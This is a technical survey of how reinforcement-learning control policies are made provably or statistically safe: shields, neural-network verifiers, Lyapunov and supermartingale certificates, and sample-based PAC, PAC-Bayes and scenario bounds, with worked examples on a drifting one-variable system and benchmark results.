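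Suppose the remaining risk budget is 10%, and an action leads either to a calm state, where the remaining risk is 2%, or to a dangerous state, where it is 50%. The action is acceptable if the probability of reaching the dangerous state is at most 16.7%. If the action led to the dangerous state in 10 of 100 trials, a shield that uses the estimate of 10% allows it. A robust shield uses the worst value in the 95% confidence interval, which is 17.6%, and blocks it. With 100 occurrences in 1,000 trials, the upper end of the interval is about 12%, so both shields allow the action.

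In the experiments, shields built as if the estimates were exact earned good rewards but often missed the required safety level when samples were scarce. The robust shields met the level but earned less until they had more data. On one version of Pacman, a small sample was not enough to build a robust shield. The safety figures come from only 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, so the theorem is the stronger evidence. Its guarantee holds with a confidence the builder chooses, provided the builder knows which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for the rarest one.

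*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) covers continuous systems. Its method learns a statistical model that attaches an error margin to each prediction, and assumes that the builder already has a linear backup controller and an invariant for it. The shield avoids some needless interventions by letting the network leave the invariant as long as the backup controller could bring the system back within a fixed number of steps, staying safe on the way. With the invariant |x| ≤ 1 in the drifting system, a move to 1.5 would pass, because the program would bring x back to 0.75.

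The trained systems had no safety violations in the final tests, though some occurred early in training, before the model was accurate. The loss of reward depended on the task. The shielded agent earned the maximum of 200 when rewarded for keeping a pole upright, but only 31 when rewarded for moving the cart at a set speed. On that second task, two methods that discourage violations without blocking them earned 152 and 171, with safety probabilities of 0.98 and 0.81. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the shield overrode the network at every step, so the backup controller earned all of the competitive-looking score of 1,000 by keeping the robot upright. Scores like this need to be read alongside the intervention rate, which shows how often the shield overrode the network.

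*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) goes further and adjusts the shield while the robot runs. Its model infers changes in friction, mass or gravity from recent movements, so nothing has to be rebuilt. The shield then samples several actions from the network, predicts where each leads, and gives priority to those with the largest safety margin. If none is predicted to be safe, it takes the least unsafe one. In simulation, the method had fewer safety violations than most alternatives for a similar reward, even under conditions outside the training range. It increased running time by 5% to 45%.

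But the guarantee is much weaker than an invariant. It limits only the long-run average rate of violations, and it holds only if the estimated prediction errors are right. With the 2% error setting used in the experiments, the bound would allow 20 violations per 1,000 steps even if a safe action were always available. That rate may be acceptable if a violation means a robot brushes against an obstacle, but not if it means the robot falls off a roof.

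### What a shield does to the reward

A network trained without a shield may keep proposing the same forbidden action after the shield overrides it, making the system jitter at the edge of the safe set. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with the shield switched on can prevent this problem. A perfect shield replaces only unsafe actions, always with safe ones, so the best behaviour the agent can learn is that of the best safe policy. Any learning algorithm that converges in ordinary environments of this kind will also converge in the shielded one.

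To count as perfect, a shield may intervene only when an action would leave the largest set of states that any policy could keep safe. In the drifting system that set is |x| < 2. If the reward is for holding x at 1.5, a shield with the invariant |x| ≤ 1 will always prevent this, however long the policy trains. The invariants from a polynomial search are usually smaller than the largest safe set, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss of reward from Zhu and colleagues' shields.

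Oh and colleagues note that computing the largest set exactly becomes impractical above six continuous variables. For a simulated car, they instead trained a neural fallback policy, and the shield ran simulations to check whether that policy could still bring the car to a safe stop. There were no violations on either of two tasks, and the reward matched or exceeded that of training without a shield.

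In other studies, the effect of shielding on learning depended on where the danger was. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents in grid worlds earned high rewards early, while an unshielded agent never learned to escape an opponent. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports slightly slower learning in most environments, and much slower learning where the obvious route was too risky and the agent had to find a detour. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains agents from fixed datasets, reports better worst-case results on small datasets and no loss on large ones. However, every unsafe state in those tests also carried a negative reward, so avoiding unsafe states also increased the agent's reward.

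Changing the shield during training can temporarily lower the reward. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward fell after some shield updates and recovered as the policy adapted. Replacing the shield after training has ended is likely to cause a similar fall, with no recovery unless training resumes.

If retraining is impossible, choosing the fallback action more carefully can help. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shields commonly pick a random safe action or use a fixed controller, ignoring later rewards. Their shield simulates the safe options a few steps ahead, and in grid worlds even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path.

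### Program, shielded network or shielded training

The program alone is the right choice when it performs well enough. In the DC motor benchmark, the process takes 12.2 steps to settle with the program instead of 11.9 with a network. If that difference is acceptable, there is little reason to keep a network in the product. The program takes little compute to run, its behaviour is easier to inspect, and it can also have a proof of progress, which a shielded network loses. Using the program alone doesn't avoid training a network, however. Zhu and colleagues failed in many attempts to train a linear rule directly for a pendulum with limited motor power, but quickly found one by using a network as the teacher.

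Adding a shield to an existing network makes sense when the program is much slower and interventions are rare. This is the case in CartPole, where speed nearly triples and the shield intervenes about once in 2,800 decisions. Adding a shield is also the quickest option when the environment has changed and the machine has to keep working.

When the shield intervenes constantly, as on the oscillator or with the new obstacle, the network needs further training with the shield on. This takes the most work, and its benefit depends on how much of the actual safe region the invariant covers. The shield also has to stay on afterwards. In Goodall and Belardinelli's experiments, the network was still unsafe at the end of training, and only the shield prevented violations.

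## Verifying the neural policy itself

A shield has to check the network's action at every step and needs a verified program to fall back on. Proving that the network's own actions meet the specification would make both unnecessary. It would also avoid the representation gap, because no program would have to imitate the network. But the checker would have to analyse thousands of weights instead of a few coefficients.

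### What "verified" can mean for a network

An input–output property concerns only the network, so proving one requires no environment model. For the drifting system, x' = 1.2x + a, one such property is that the network's action stays within 0.5 of −0.7x whenever |x| ≤ 1. In most systems a property like this would not establish safety, but it does here, as the previous section explained.

A reachability proof covers a fixed number of steps. The checker combines the network with the environment model and computes a set containing every state the system could reach at each step, as in König and colleagues' cart-pole proofs.

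A proof for unlimited time needs an inductive invariant or another certificate, which someone has to find first. The checker then has to examine only one step, but from every state in a region.

### How a verifier bounds a network

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough to write the proportional policy as a network:

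a = −0.7 ReLU(x) + 0.7 ReLU(−x)

The crudest way to bound the next state is to bound each part separately. If |x| ≤ 1, each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so a lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Since 1.2x lies between −1.2 and 1.2, x' lies between −1.9 and 1.9. The true range is only −0.5 to 0.5, because the action always pushes against the drift, and bounding the parts separately doesn't account for this. A second step widens the computed range to ±3.61, well past the unsafe limit of 2, although the true range halves at each step.

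Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a verifier that keeps track of this dependence. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For an input z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any α from 0 to 1. Substituting these lines into the transition gives

x' ≤ 0.35 + (0.85 − 0.7α)x

Over |x| ≤ 1, the upper bound on x' is 1.2 with α = 0, which is too loose to prove that the state stays in this interval, and 0.5 with α = 1, which is exact. The same calculation for the lower bound gives x' ≥ −0.5, so |x| ≤ 1 is an inductive invariant and the network is safe forever. In larger networks, the verifier adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the bound.

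If the lines are still too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound, which splits the region and bounds each piece separately. Splitting the example at x = 0 fixes the sign of both ReLU inputs, so the bounds become exact for any α. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once. The verifier also searches the pieces for counterexamples. The faulty network from the previous section outputs +1 when x is between 0.90 and 0.91, so no correct bound can certify the piece that contains this strip. As the pieces shrink, a counterexample such as x = 0.905 becomes easier to find.

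The verifier may also run out of time before it finds a proof or a counterexample. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls this result inconclusive. It is common because each ReLU whose input can be positive or negative may double the number of cases to check.

### How far fixed-horizon proofs reach

The best public measure of progress is ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of tools that verify networks together with the systems they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the systems have at most 12 state variables. The table gives the time each tool needed for a proof on some of the tasks. A dash means the results list no attempt.

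| Task | State variables | Period covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | No proof | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | – | No proof |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | No proof |
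| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No proof | – | – | No proof |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty. The docking task has only four variables and fairly simple dynamics, but the permitted speed depends on the distance through a nonlinear formula, and no tool has solved it. Cart-pole also has four variables, but its network acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps, and each step can loosen the bounds. CORA verified cart-pole only after shrinking every side of the box of starting states to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor safe only after all six sides of its starting box were made 100 times shorter, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

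The training method can greatly affect verification time. The two navigation networks are the same size, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other. A builder who intends to verify a network should therefore choose the training method with verification in mind.

The set of solved tasks barely changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Akinwande and colleagues made faster progress on discrete-time versions of the benchmarks. Their tool represents the network and the environment model as a single calculation and can split the set of states partway through a run as well as at the start. It certified six of the eight tasks whose specifications hold and ran 3.5 to 1,000 times faster than two earlier tools of a similar design.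 Neither it nor the five tools they compared it with could certify the quadrotor or the docking task.

The same network can pass or fail verification depending on how its environment is modelled. One specification requires a pendulum's angle to stay between 0 and 1 radian during the second half of a one-second run. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a pendulum that moves continuously while the controller holds each action for 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, instead used a model in which the network adjusts its action continuously, and found a run that violates the specification. Akinwande and colleagues, who approximate the motion with Euler's method, also report that the specification fails.

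### Lyapunov functions

For unlimited time, the usual certificate of progress is a Lyapunov function. Suppose the system should settle at the state 0. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function if

- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- V(x') < V(x) whenever the policy takes the system from a state x other than 0 to x'.

A barrier certificate only has to show that the system avoids unsafe states, while a Lyapunov function that falls at every step shows that the system approaches its target. For the proportional policy, V = x² is such a function, since x' = 0.5x gives V(x') = 0.25x². A Lyapunov function can also prove safety. For any limit ρ, a run that starts in the set V ≤ ρ stays there, so the set is an inductive invariant if it contains every starting state and no unsafe one.

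The conditions often hold only near the target. Suppose again that the motor can push by at most 0.1, and that the proportional policy's action is capped at that limit. Starting from |x| < 0.5, the drift still shrinks, but starting from 0.6 it grows. A check that V = x² falls everywhere in |x| ≤ 1 therefore fails, even though the policy works close to 0. Li and colleagues have the verifier check the weaker condition that, at every state in the box, either V(x) > ρ or V falls. With ρ = 0.2 the check succeeds and proves that the system settles from every start with |x| ≤ 0.44. Engineers call the full set of starts from which a system settles its region of attraction.

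Verification is also difficult very close to the target. At x = 0.001, V decreases by less than a millionth in one step, so even slightly loose bounds hide the decrease. Most proofs therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) recommends leaving out a set of the form V ≤ c instead of a box. In a system that moves continuously, V decreases on the edge of that set, so a run that enters it cannot leave, which a box does not guarantee. Cao and colleagues need no exclusion because they prove the exact inequality in Lean, but their certificates and controllers are formulas, not networks.

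### The learner–verifier loop

V can itself be a neural network, which can take shapes that a low-degree polynomial can't. Training it follows the same pattern as the synthesis of programs from counterexamples:

1. Sample states and train V with a loss that is zero wherever the conditions hold and grows with each violation.
2. Ask a verifier to prove the conditions over the whole region.
3. If it finds a violation, add that state to the samples and return to step 1.

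Consider the policy a = −1.7x, which gives x' = −0.5x, so the drift halves and changes sign at each step. Let the certificate be a network with two weights, V(x) = w₁ReLU(x) + w₂ReLU(−x). Suppose the first samples are all negative and training stops at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3. At x = −1, V falls from 3 to 0.5. But the verifier finds that at x = 1 the next state is −0.5, and V rises from 1 to 1.5. Retraining with this state included might give w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 2.5. V then falls from 1.5 to 1.25 at x = 1 and from 2.5 to 0.75 at x = −1. Because this V grows in proportion to the drift on each side of 0, it also falls at every other state except 0, and the proof succeeds.

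If the policy is unstable, no certificate exists and the loop never finishes. Many researchers therefore train the policy and the certificate together, so that they can fix a violation by changing either one. This makes a proof much more likely, but the policy they verify has been trained to be provable and differs from the one that reinforcement learning produced.

The choice of environment model may also depend on the verifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a Lyapunov benchmark for a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. The benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that verifiers don't have to handle sines or cosines. As with Taylor approximations, the proof then needs a bound on the approximation error.

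### Certificates that may rise for a while

A policy found by reinforcement learning rarely comes with a function V that falls at every step. A pendulum with a weak motor, for example, has to swing back and forth before it can reach the top. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) requires only that a weighted sum of V over the next M steps, divided by M, is lower than V's present value. The weights must be non-negative and add up to at least M.

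Under this rule, the certificate that the verifier rejected above, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 3, is valid. From x = 1, V goes from 1 to 1.5 and then to 0.25. With M = 2 and the weights 0.4 and 1.6, the average is (0.4 × 1.5 + 1.6 × 0.25)/2 = 0.5, which is below the starting value of 1. From x = −1, the average is 0.7, which is below the starting value of 3.

With this relaxation, the set V ≤ 1 is no longer an inductive invariant, because it contains x = 1 but not the next state, −0.5, where V = 1.5. The system still settles, but it may pass through an unsafe state on the way, so safety requires a separate proof.

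Long and colleagues add a correction to the value function that reinforcement learning already provides, which estimates future cost or reward from each state. They test this on the one-variable system x' = 2x + a, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later costs count. The optimal policy is stable whenever the factor is above 1/3. The ordinary one-step certificate proves stability only above 0.81, and a two-step version proves it above 0.62. Averaging over more steps brings the threshold closer to 1/3.

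Long and colleagues took policies already trained by standard algorithms and trained networks to represent the correction and the weights, with M = 15 for a pendulum and M = 20 for cart-pole. The condition held at all 10,000 test states for the pendulum and all one million for cart-pole. They call these policies certified, but they tested the condition only at sampled states, which does not prove that it holds at the others.

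Long and colleagues' formal proofs cover controllers that they trained together with the certificate, on three systems with up to six state variables. Moving from one step to three more than doubled the proved region for a pendulum, from a volume of 42.9 to 89.6, but enlarged it by only about 10% for a path-following vehicle and a quadrotor. The proofs also took longer because the verifier had to bound several future states instead of one. Long and colleagues acknowledge that proving the condition for an existing policy with learned weights is still too hard for current tools.

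### Reach-avoid supermartingales

If gusts of wind have no maximum size, the drifting system can't be safe with certainty under any policy. A reach-avoid supermartingale instead gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal before any unsafe state. (In probability theory, a supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average.) To prove a probability of at least p, a function V must satisfy four conditions:

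- V is never negative;
- V ≤ 1 at every starting state;
- V ≥ 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state;
- from every state outside the goal where V < 1/(1 − p), the average of V over the possible next states is lower than V by at least some fixed ε > 0.

V starts at 1 or less and never rises on average before the run reaches the goal or the threshold 1/(1 − p). If more than a fraction 1 − p of runs reached the threshold, those runs alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. So the probability of reaching an unsafe state before the goal is at most 1 − p. A run can't continue forever without reaching either the goal or the threshold, because V would keep falling by ε on average and become negative. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with probability at least p.

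For example, the proportional policy gives x' = 0.5x + d, where d is a normally distributed random push with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. The system starts with |x| ≤ 1, states with |x| ≥ 2 are unsafe, and the goal is |x| ≤ 0.5. With V = x², every starting state has V ≤ 1 and every unsafe state has V ≥ 4, so 1/(1 − p) = 4 and p = 75%. The average of V at the next state is 0.25x² + 0.09. Outside the goal, x² is above 0.25, so V falls by more than 0.09 on average, and all four conditions hold.

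The certificate V = x⁴ gives a better bound for the same policy. It also satisfies the conditions, and because it is at least 16 at every unsafe state, it proves that the system stays safe with probability at least 93.75%. This bound is still pessimistic, because from x = 1 only a push of at least five standard deviations can make the next state unsafe. Training V as a network in a learner–verifier loop can tighten the bound further, but the verifier must then also bound an average over all possible pushes. The guarantee holds for every permitted starting state, but it depends on the assumed distribution of the pushes.

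### Networks written by a language model

In weight-space programming (Gross, 2026, *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*), a language model writes every weight of the network, without any training. This is possible for small networks because ReLUs can encode exact rules. If x is a whole number, ReLU(x − c + 1) − ReLU(x − c) equals 1 when x ≥ c and 0 otherwise, so a few neurons can express "if fuel is at least 4 and there is a passenger, drive on".

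The language model receives the environment model, the specification and the shape of the network. Storm, a program for analysing random processes, then follows the policy from the starting state through every state it can reach, and calculates the probability that the policy meets the specification. If the probability is too low, the language model edits the weights. Storm uses only the network's action in each state, not its weights, so the difficulty of verification depends mainly on the number of states. This works only for environments with a finite number of states, and the largest used here had 16,496.

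Gross ran two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, three times each on three environments. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability before the models received any corrections from Storm. In the hardest environment, a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid has to complete two jobs and refuel in between. Two of the networks for this environment chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with certainty.

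Gross also required that the taxi never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then corrected the network from a list of optimal actions, which raised its agreement with them from 37.9% to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored it to 1. A network's agreement with an expert therefore can't substitute for a proof that it meets the requirement.

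Each proof also covers only the task in the model. When Gross gave the six two-job networks a third job, four completed it with certainty and two never did. Those two failed after the second job, in states that the original task never reaches.

Even though the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, 40 of the language models' 95 answers had the wrong shape, usually because a table of weights had one or two rows too many or too few. An automatic check caught these errors, but the method is unlikely to extend to networks with many thousands of weights.

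### Is program extraction still necessary?

Some neural policies can be verified directly, without extracting a program first. All four ARCH-COMP tools verified the cruise-control network in under four seconds. If the specification requires only five seconds of safety, extracting a program would take more work and probably lose performance. The same is true when the environment has a few thousand states and the model checker Storm can explore them all.

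Programs still have a large advantage for long horizons and many variables. Zhu and colleagues proved safety for unlimited time on a platoon of cars with 16 variables and an oscillator with 18, while the ARCH-COMP proofs cover at most 12 variables for a limited time. The formal proofs for unlimited time by Long and colleagues reached six variables and needed controllers trained for the purpose. The comparison is rough because the systems differ, but a linear rule makes a proof barely harder, whereas every neuron may add another case to check.

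A program is also easier to repair than a network. Bastani and colleagues, for example, fixed the Pong tree by changing one node. When a network fails a check, its builder can usually only retrain it and try again, with no assurance that the new network will pass or that retraining has not created faults elsewhere. If the check is inconclusive, the builder may not even know what to change.

For networks too large to analyse, a shield is still the practical option. A builder with a small network can reasonably try direct verification first, because an attempt often takes only minutes. If robust training does not produce a network that the verifier can handle, the builder can extract a program instead.

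## Guarantees from samples when there is no exact model

Nearly every proof so far starts from an environment model written as equations or a table of probabilities. Nobody can write such a model for all the objects a robot hand may have to grasp, or all the places a drone may fly. But an engineer can often collect examples, or run a simulator whose code is too complicated for a checker to analyse. These samples support a bound on the probability of failure, which holds with a stated confidence and only for environments drawn in the same way as the samples.

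### Testing a finished policy

Suppose a builder finishes a policy and then tests it in 1,000 new environments, drawn independently from the distribution the policy will meet in use. If the policy passes in all of them, the builder can claim with 99% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.46%. The confidence is 99% because a policy with failure rate p would pass all 1,000 tests with probability (1 − p)^1000, which is 1% when p is about 0.46% and smaller when p is higher.

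If a policy passes all N tests, the upper bound on its failure rate is roughly ln(1/δ)/N, where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the policy or the complexity of the environment, so it works for both large networks and short programs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes this approach, statistical model checking, as a way to handle systems with too many states for exact checkers. If a policy fails 3 of 1,000 tests, the bound on its failure rate is still about 1.0%.

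Ruling out rare failures takes many tests. To show that a policy's failure rate is below one in a million, we need about 4.6 million tests without a failure. The cart-pole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million starts would almost certainly pass 1,000 tests, and the resulting bound of 0.46% on its failure rate would be correct but would not reveal the fault.

The tests must also be independent. If the 1,000 environments are rooms in 10 buildings, with 100 from each, they provide only 10 independent samples of buildings. We can then conclude with 99% confidence only that, in fewer than 37% of new buildings, the policy would fail in at least one of 100 rooms sampled the same way.

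Each test run also has to end, so the bound covers only a fixed number of steps. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) removes this limit for environments with finitely many states. Its algorithm estimates the probability of ever reaching a target, but the user must supply a lower bound on the smallest transition probability. Yang and colleagues' impossibility result implies that extra knowledge of this kind is needed. Ashok and colleagues report that earlier methods could take longer than the age of the universe for a handful of states, while theirs often gives reasonably precise results within minutes.

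### Choosing a program by its training results

The calculation changes if the builder uses the 1,000 environments to choose the program. Suppose there are 2^40 candidates, about a trillion, and a search returns one that passes in every training environment. A program with a failure rate above ε passes them all with probability at most e^(−1000ε). But there may be up to a trillion such programs, so the chance that at least one gets lucky can be as high as 2^40 × e^(−1000ε). Setting this to 1% gives

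ε = (40 ln 2 + ln 100)/1000 ≈ 3.2%

The ln 100 term accounts for the confidence level, as before, and the 40 ln 2 term for the choice of program. Each extra bit in the program's description adds about 0.07 percentage points to the bound.

| Length of description | Bound from 1,000 training environments |
|---|---|
| 0 bits (policy fixed in advance) | 0.46% |
| 10 bits | 1.2% |
| 40 bits | 3.2% |
| 200 bits | 14% |
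| 1.6 million bits | None (the formula exceeds 100%) |

The last row describes a network roughly the size of Zhu and colleagues' pendulum network, with nearly fifty thousand 32-bit weights. It would need about 34 million training environments to get the 3.2% bound. The network may still generalise well, but counting bits cannot show that it does.

The formula can cover programs of every length at once. The builder fixes a binary code in which no program's code is the beginning of another's, and allows a program of L bits an error chance of 0.01 × 2^(−L). These allowances add up to at most 0.01. The builder must choose the programming language before seeing the training environments, because otherwise they could add a one-word command that stands for the winning program. The count must also include every program the search could have returned. Carvalho and colleagues' hill-climbing search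 evaluated up to a million programs, but different training environments would have led it to different programs.

If the chosen program passes tests in 1,000 fresh environments, the bound returns to 0.46%, whatever the program's length. A builder with only 1,000 environments in total usually does better by holding some back for testing. Training on 500 and passing the other 500 gives a bound of 0.92%. At 99% confidence, the length bound beats this even split only when there are fewer than 100 candidate programs. The length bound is mainly useful when a builder needs every environment for training or wants to reuse a test set. For example, if 100 finished programs are tested on the same 1,000 environments and the chosen one passes them all, its bound is (ln 100 + ln 100)/1000, or 0.92%.

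### PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments

A bound that depends on the full length of the program is looser than necessary when many programs would do equally well. Suppose that 2^30 of the 2^40 candidates pass in all the training environments, and the builder picks one of these at random. The training data have then narrowed the choice by a factor of only 2^10. PAC-Bayes bounds depend on this factor instead of the program's full length.

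The builder fixes a probability distribution P₀ over policies before seeing the data and ends up with another distribution, P, after training. With confidence 1 − δ, a standard form of the bound is

D(Ĉ‖C) ≤ [D(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)]/N

Here Ĉ is the average cost in the N training environments and C is the expected cost in new ones, both on a scale from 0 to 1. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. In the example, D(P‖P₀) is 10 ln 2, and with no training failures the left side is −ln(1 − C), so the expected failure rate is at most 1.6%. If the builder used one particular program instead, D(P‖P₀) would be 40 ln 2 and the bound would be 3.6%. The 1.6% bound applies to the average over the random choice of policy, so an unlucky draw could fail more often.

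*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies this theory to robots. It assumes that the training and future environments are independent draws from one distribution, and that any policy's performance in each training environment can be calculated, usually by simulation. The training method minimises the bound itself, so it moves further from P₀ only if performance in the training environments improves enough to lower the bound.

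In the obstacle-avoidance experiment, a simulated ground robot with a depth sensor trained in 1,000 environments. The bound guarantees that, on average, it crosses at least 87.9% of new environments without a collision. For a neural policy that grasps objects, training on 2,000 objects gave a guaranteed success rate of 70.6%. A bound that allows a collision in about one environment in eight is far too weak for a safety certificate. The grasping result is still impressive, because the program-length formula would give no bound for a network of any useful size.

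Majumdar and colleagues also trained a policy for a small drone in 1,000 simulated environments, with a guaranteed success rate of 88.6%. The real drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This agrees with the guarantee but is weak evidence for it, since 2 failures in 20 trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 28%.

### Certificates learned from trajectories

The scenario approach instead measures complexity by the number of samples that determine the result. Suppose an engineer measures 1,000 random pushes on the drifting system and assumes that future pushes will lie between the smallest and the largest. Only those two measurements determine the interval. Deleting the other 998 would not change it, so they can be used to test the interval, and all of them fall inside it. With 99% confidence, the probability that a new push falls outside the interval is below 0.66%.

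That bound applies to a single push. In a run of 200 independent pushes, the chance that at least one falls outside could be as high as 73%, so the engineer should sample whole runs to get a guarantee about runs.

A compression set is a subset of the samples that would give the same result as using all of them. *Data-driven certificate synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2026) uses the size of this set to bound the risk of a neural certificate learned from trajectories. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the worst violation of the certificate's conditions. It adds a trajectory to the compression set if the trajectory violates the conditions more than those already in the set and pulls the weights in a conflicting direction. If violations remain, a second procedure discards the trajectories in the set and trains again, but still counts the discarded trajectories towards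 the set's size. The size of the set, and so the risk bound, depends on how hard the problem is and not directly on the number of variables or weights.

The theorem requires independent trajectories from one distribution and assumes that no single trajectory has positive probability. The coin toss between starts of 1 and −1 in the patchy example would break this assumption. Rickard and colleagues used 1,000 trajectories and 99.999% confidence, and compared their method with simply checking whether each trajectory met the specification.

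| Task | Risk bound with a certificate | Time | Risk bound from direct checks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 2 variables | 2.6% | 4.6 h | 1.8% | 2.5 s |
| Stay safe, 2 variables | 5.2% | 2.2 h | 1.8% | 7 s |
| Reach a goal safely, 2 variables | 3.7% | 5.6 h | 1.8% | 7 s |
| Stay safe, 8 variables | 1.9% | 0.3 s | 1.8% | 2.3 s |
| Stay safe, 2 variables, some starts unsafe | 38.8% | 5.0 h | 4.2% | 3.2 s |

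Testing the policy directly gave a tighter upper bound on the failure rate than the certificate every time. In the last task, about 1.1% of new trajectories became unsafe, far below the certificate's bound of 38.8%. Rickard and colleagues argue that a certificate is valuable in itself and could later help to design controllers, but direct testing is better for a builder who only wants to know the failure rate. The learned function also gives a weaker guarantee than the barrier certificates in earlier sections, because nobody has checked how it changes along trajectories outside the sample.

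Rickard and colleagues compare their method with an earlier one that gives a stronger guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the system is safe from every starting state. The earlier method requires the user to know a limit on how sharply the system's behaviour can change between nearby states, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. For a motor with two variables, it needed 257,149 samples, while 1,000 were enough for Rickard and colleagues to bound the risk at 1%. For a system with four variables, even 10^19 samples gave the earlier method no useful confidence.

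### Environments with unknown parameters

Differences between environments often come from a few hidden quantities, such as wind strength and direction. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) samples a finite number of values of such quantities and computes a policy that is robust to all of them, with the aim of performing well under new values too.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, deal with a harder case, in which nobody knows the transition probabilities even in the sampled environments. Their example is a drone that must reach a target zone without hitting obstacles. In light wind it could take the short route, but a robust policy may take a longer one through less cluttered space. Every new day brings new weather, and the only information about it comes from flights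 on that day. The method has four steps:

1. Train a policy on one group of days.
2. On each day in a separate verification group, record how often each action leads to each next state, and calculate an interval for every transition probability.
3. Find the policy's lowest success probability under any values within those intervals.
4. Apply the scenario approach to these results to bound the risk that a new day's success probability falls below a chosen level.

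As a simplified calculation, suppose there are 300 verification days, and the lower limit on the policy's performance for each day is wrong with probability at most 1 in 100,000. All 300 limits are then correct with probability at least 99.7%. For 99% confidence overall, this leaves a 0.7% chance of error from the sampling of days. With that overall confidence, the probability that the policy performs worse on a new day than the lowest of the 300 limits is at most about 1.6%. If the lowest limit is a success probability of 80%, the guarantee is therefore "at least 80% on all but about 1.6% of days". Schnitzer and colleagues prove a more general theorem that combines the two sources of error.

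One stormy day could lower that limit to 30%. The method therefore lets the user discard some of the worst days in exchange for a higher risk bound. In the example, a builder who decides in advance to discard five can use the sixth-lowest limit, with a risk bound of about 4.5%. More flights per day would tighten the intervals in step 2, but only more days can reduce the risk that a new day is unlike the ones seen so far. The theorem doesn't depend on how the policy was trained or on the number of states. Schnitzer and colleagues report tight bounds on a range of benchmarks.

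### Retraining on the failures: SMC-ES

A builder can also use failed tests to improve the policy. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) puts statistical testing inside a loop like the counterexample-guided one for programs. The method trains a neural policy on a small set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. Training uses a random search over the policy's weights, like the one that Zhu and colleagues use for programs. The method then tests the policy on fresh scenarios, adds any failures to the training set, and repeats until the policy passes or the computing budget runs out. The final certificate gives 99% confidence that the policy breaks a safety requirement or earns less than a stated reward in at most 1% of scenarios.

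They first applied the safety part of this test to 25 publicly available policies for four simulated walking and hopping robots. Only 6 passed, and none of those was for Humanoid, the most difficult robot, which had four policies in the test. The next table compares the rewards SMC-ES could certify with the best average other methods had reported.

| Robot | SMC-ES, certified reward | Best other method, average reward |
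|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 |

The comparison understates SMC-ES's performance, because at least 99% of its scenarios should reach the certified figure, while a good average can include many bad runs. However, SMC-ES uses more computing time. The Humanoid task took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or nearly 11,000 processor-hours, whereas the other methods needed roughly 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

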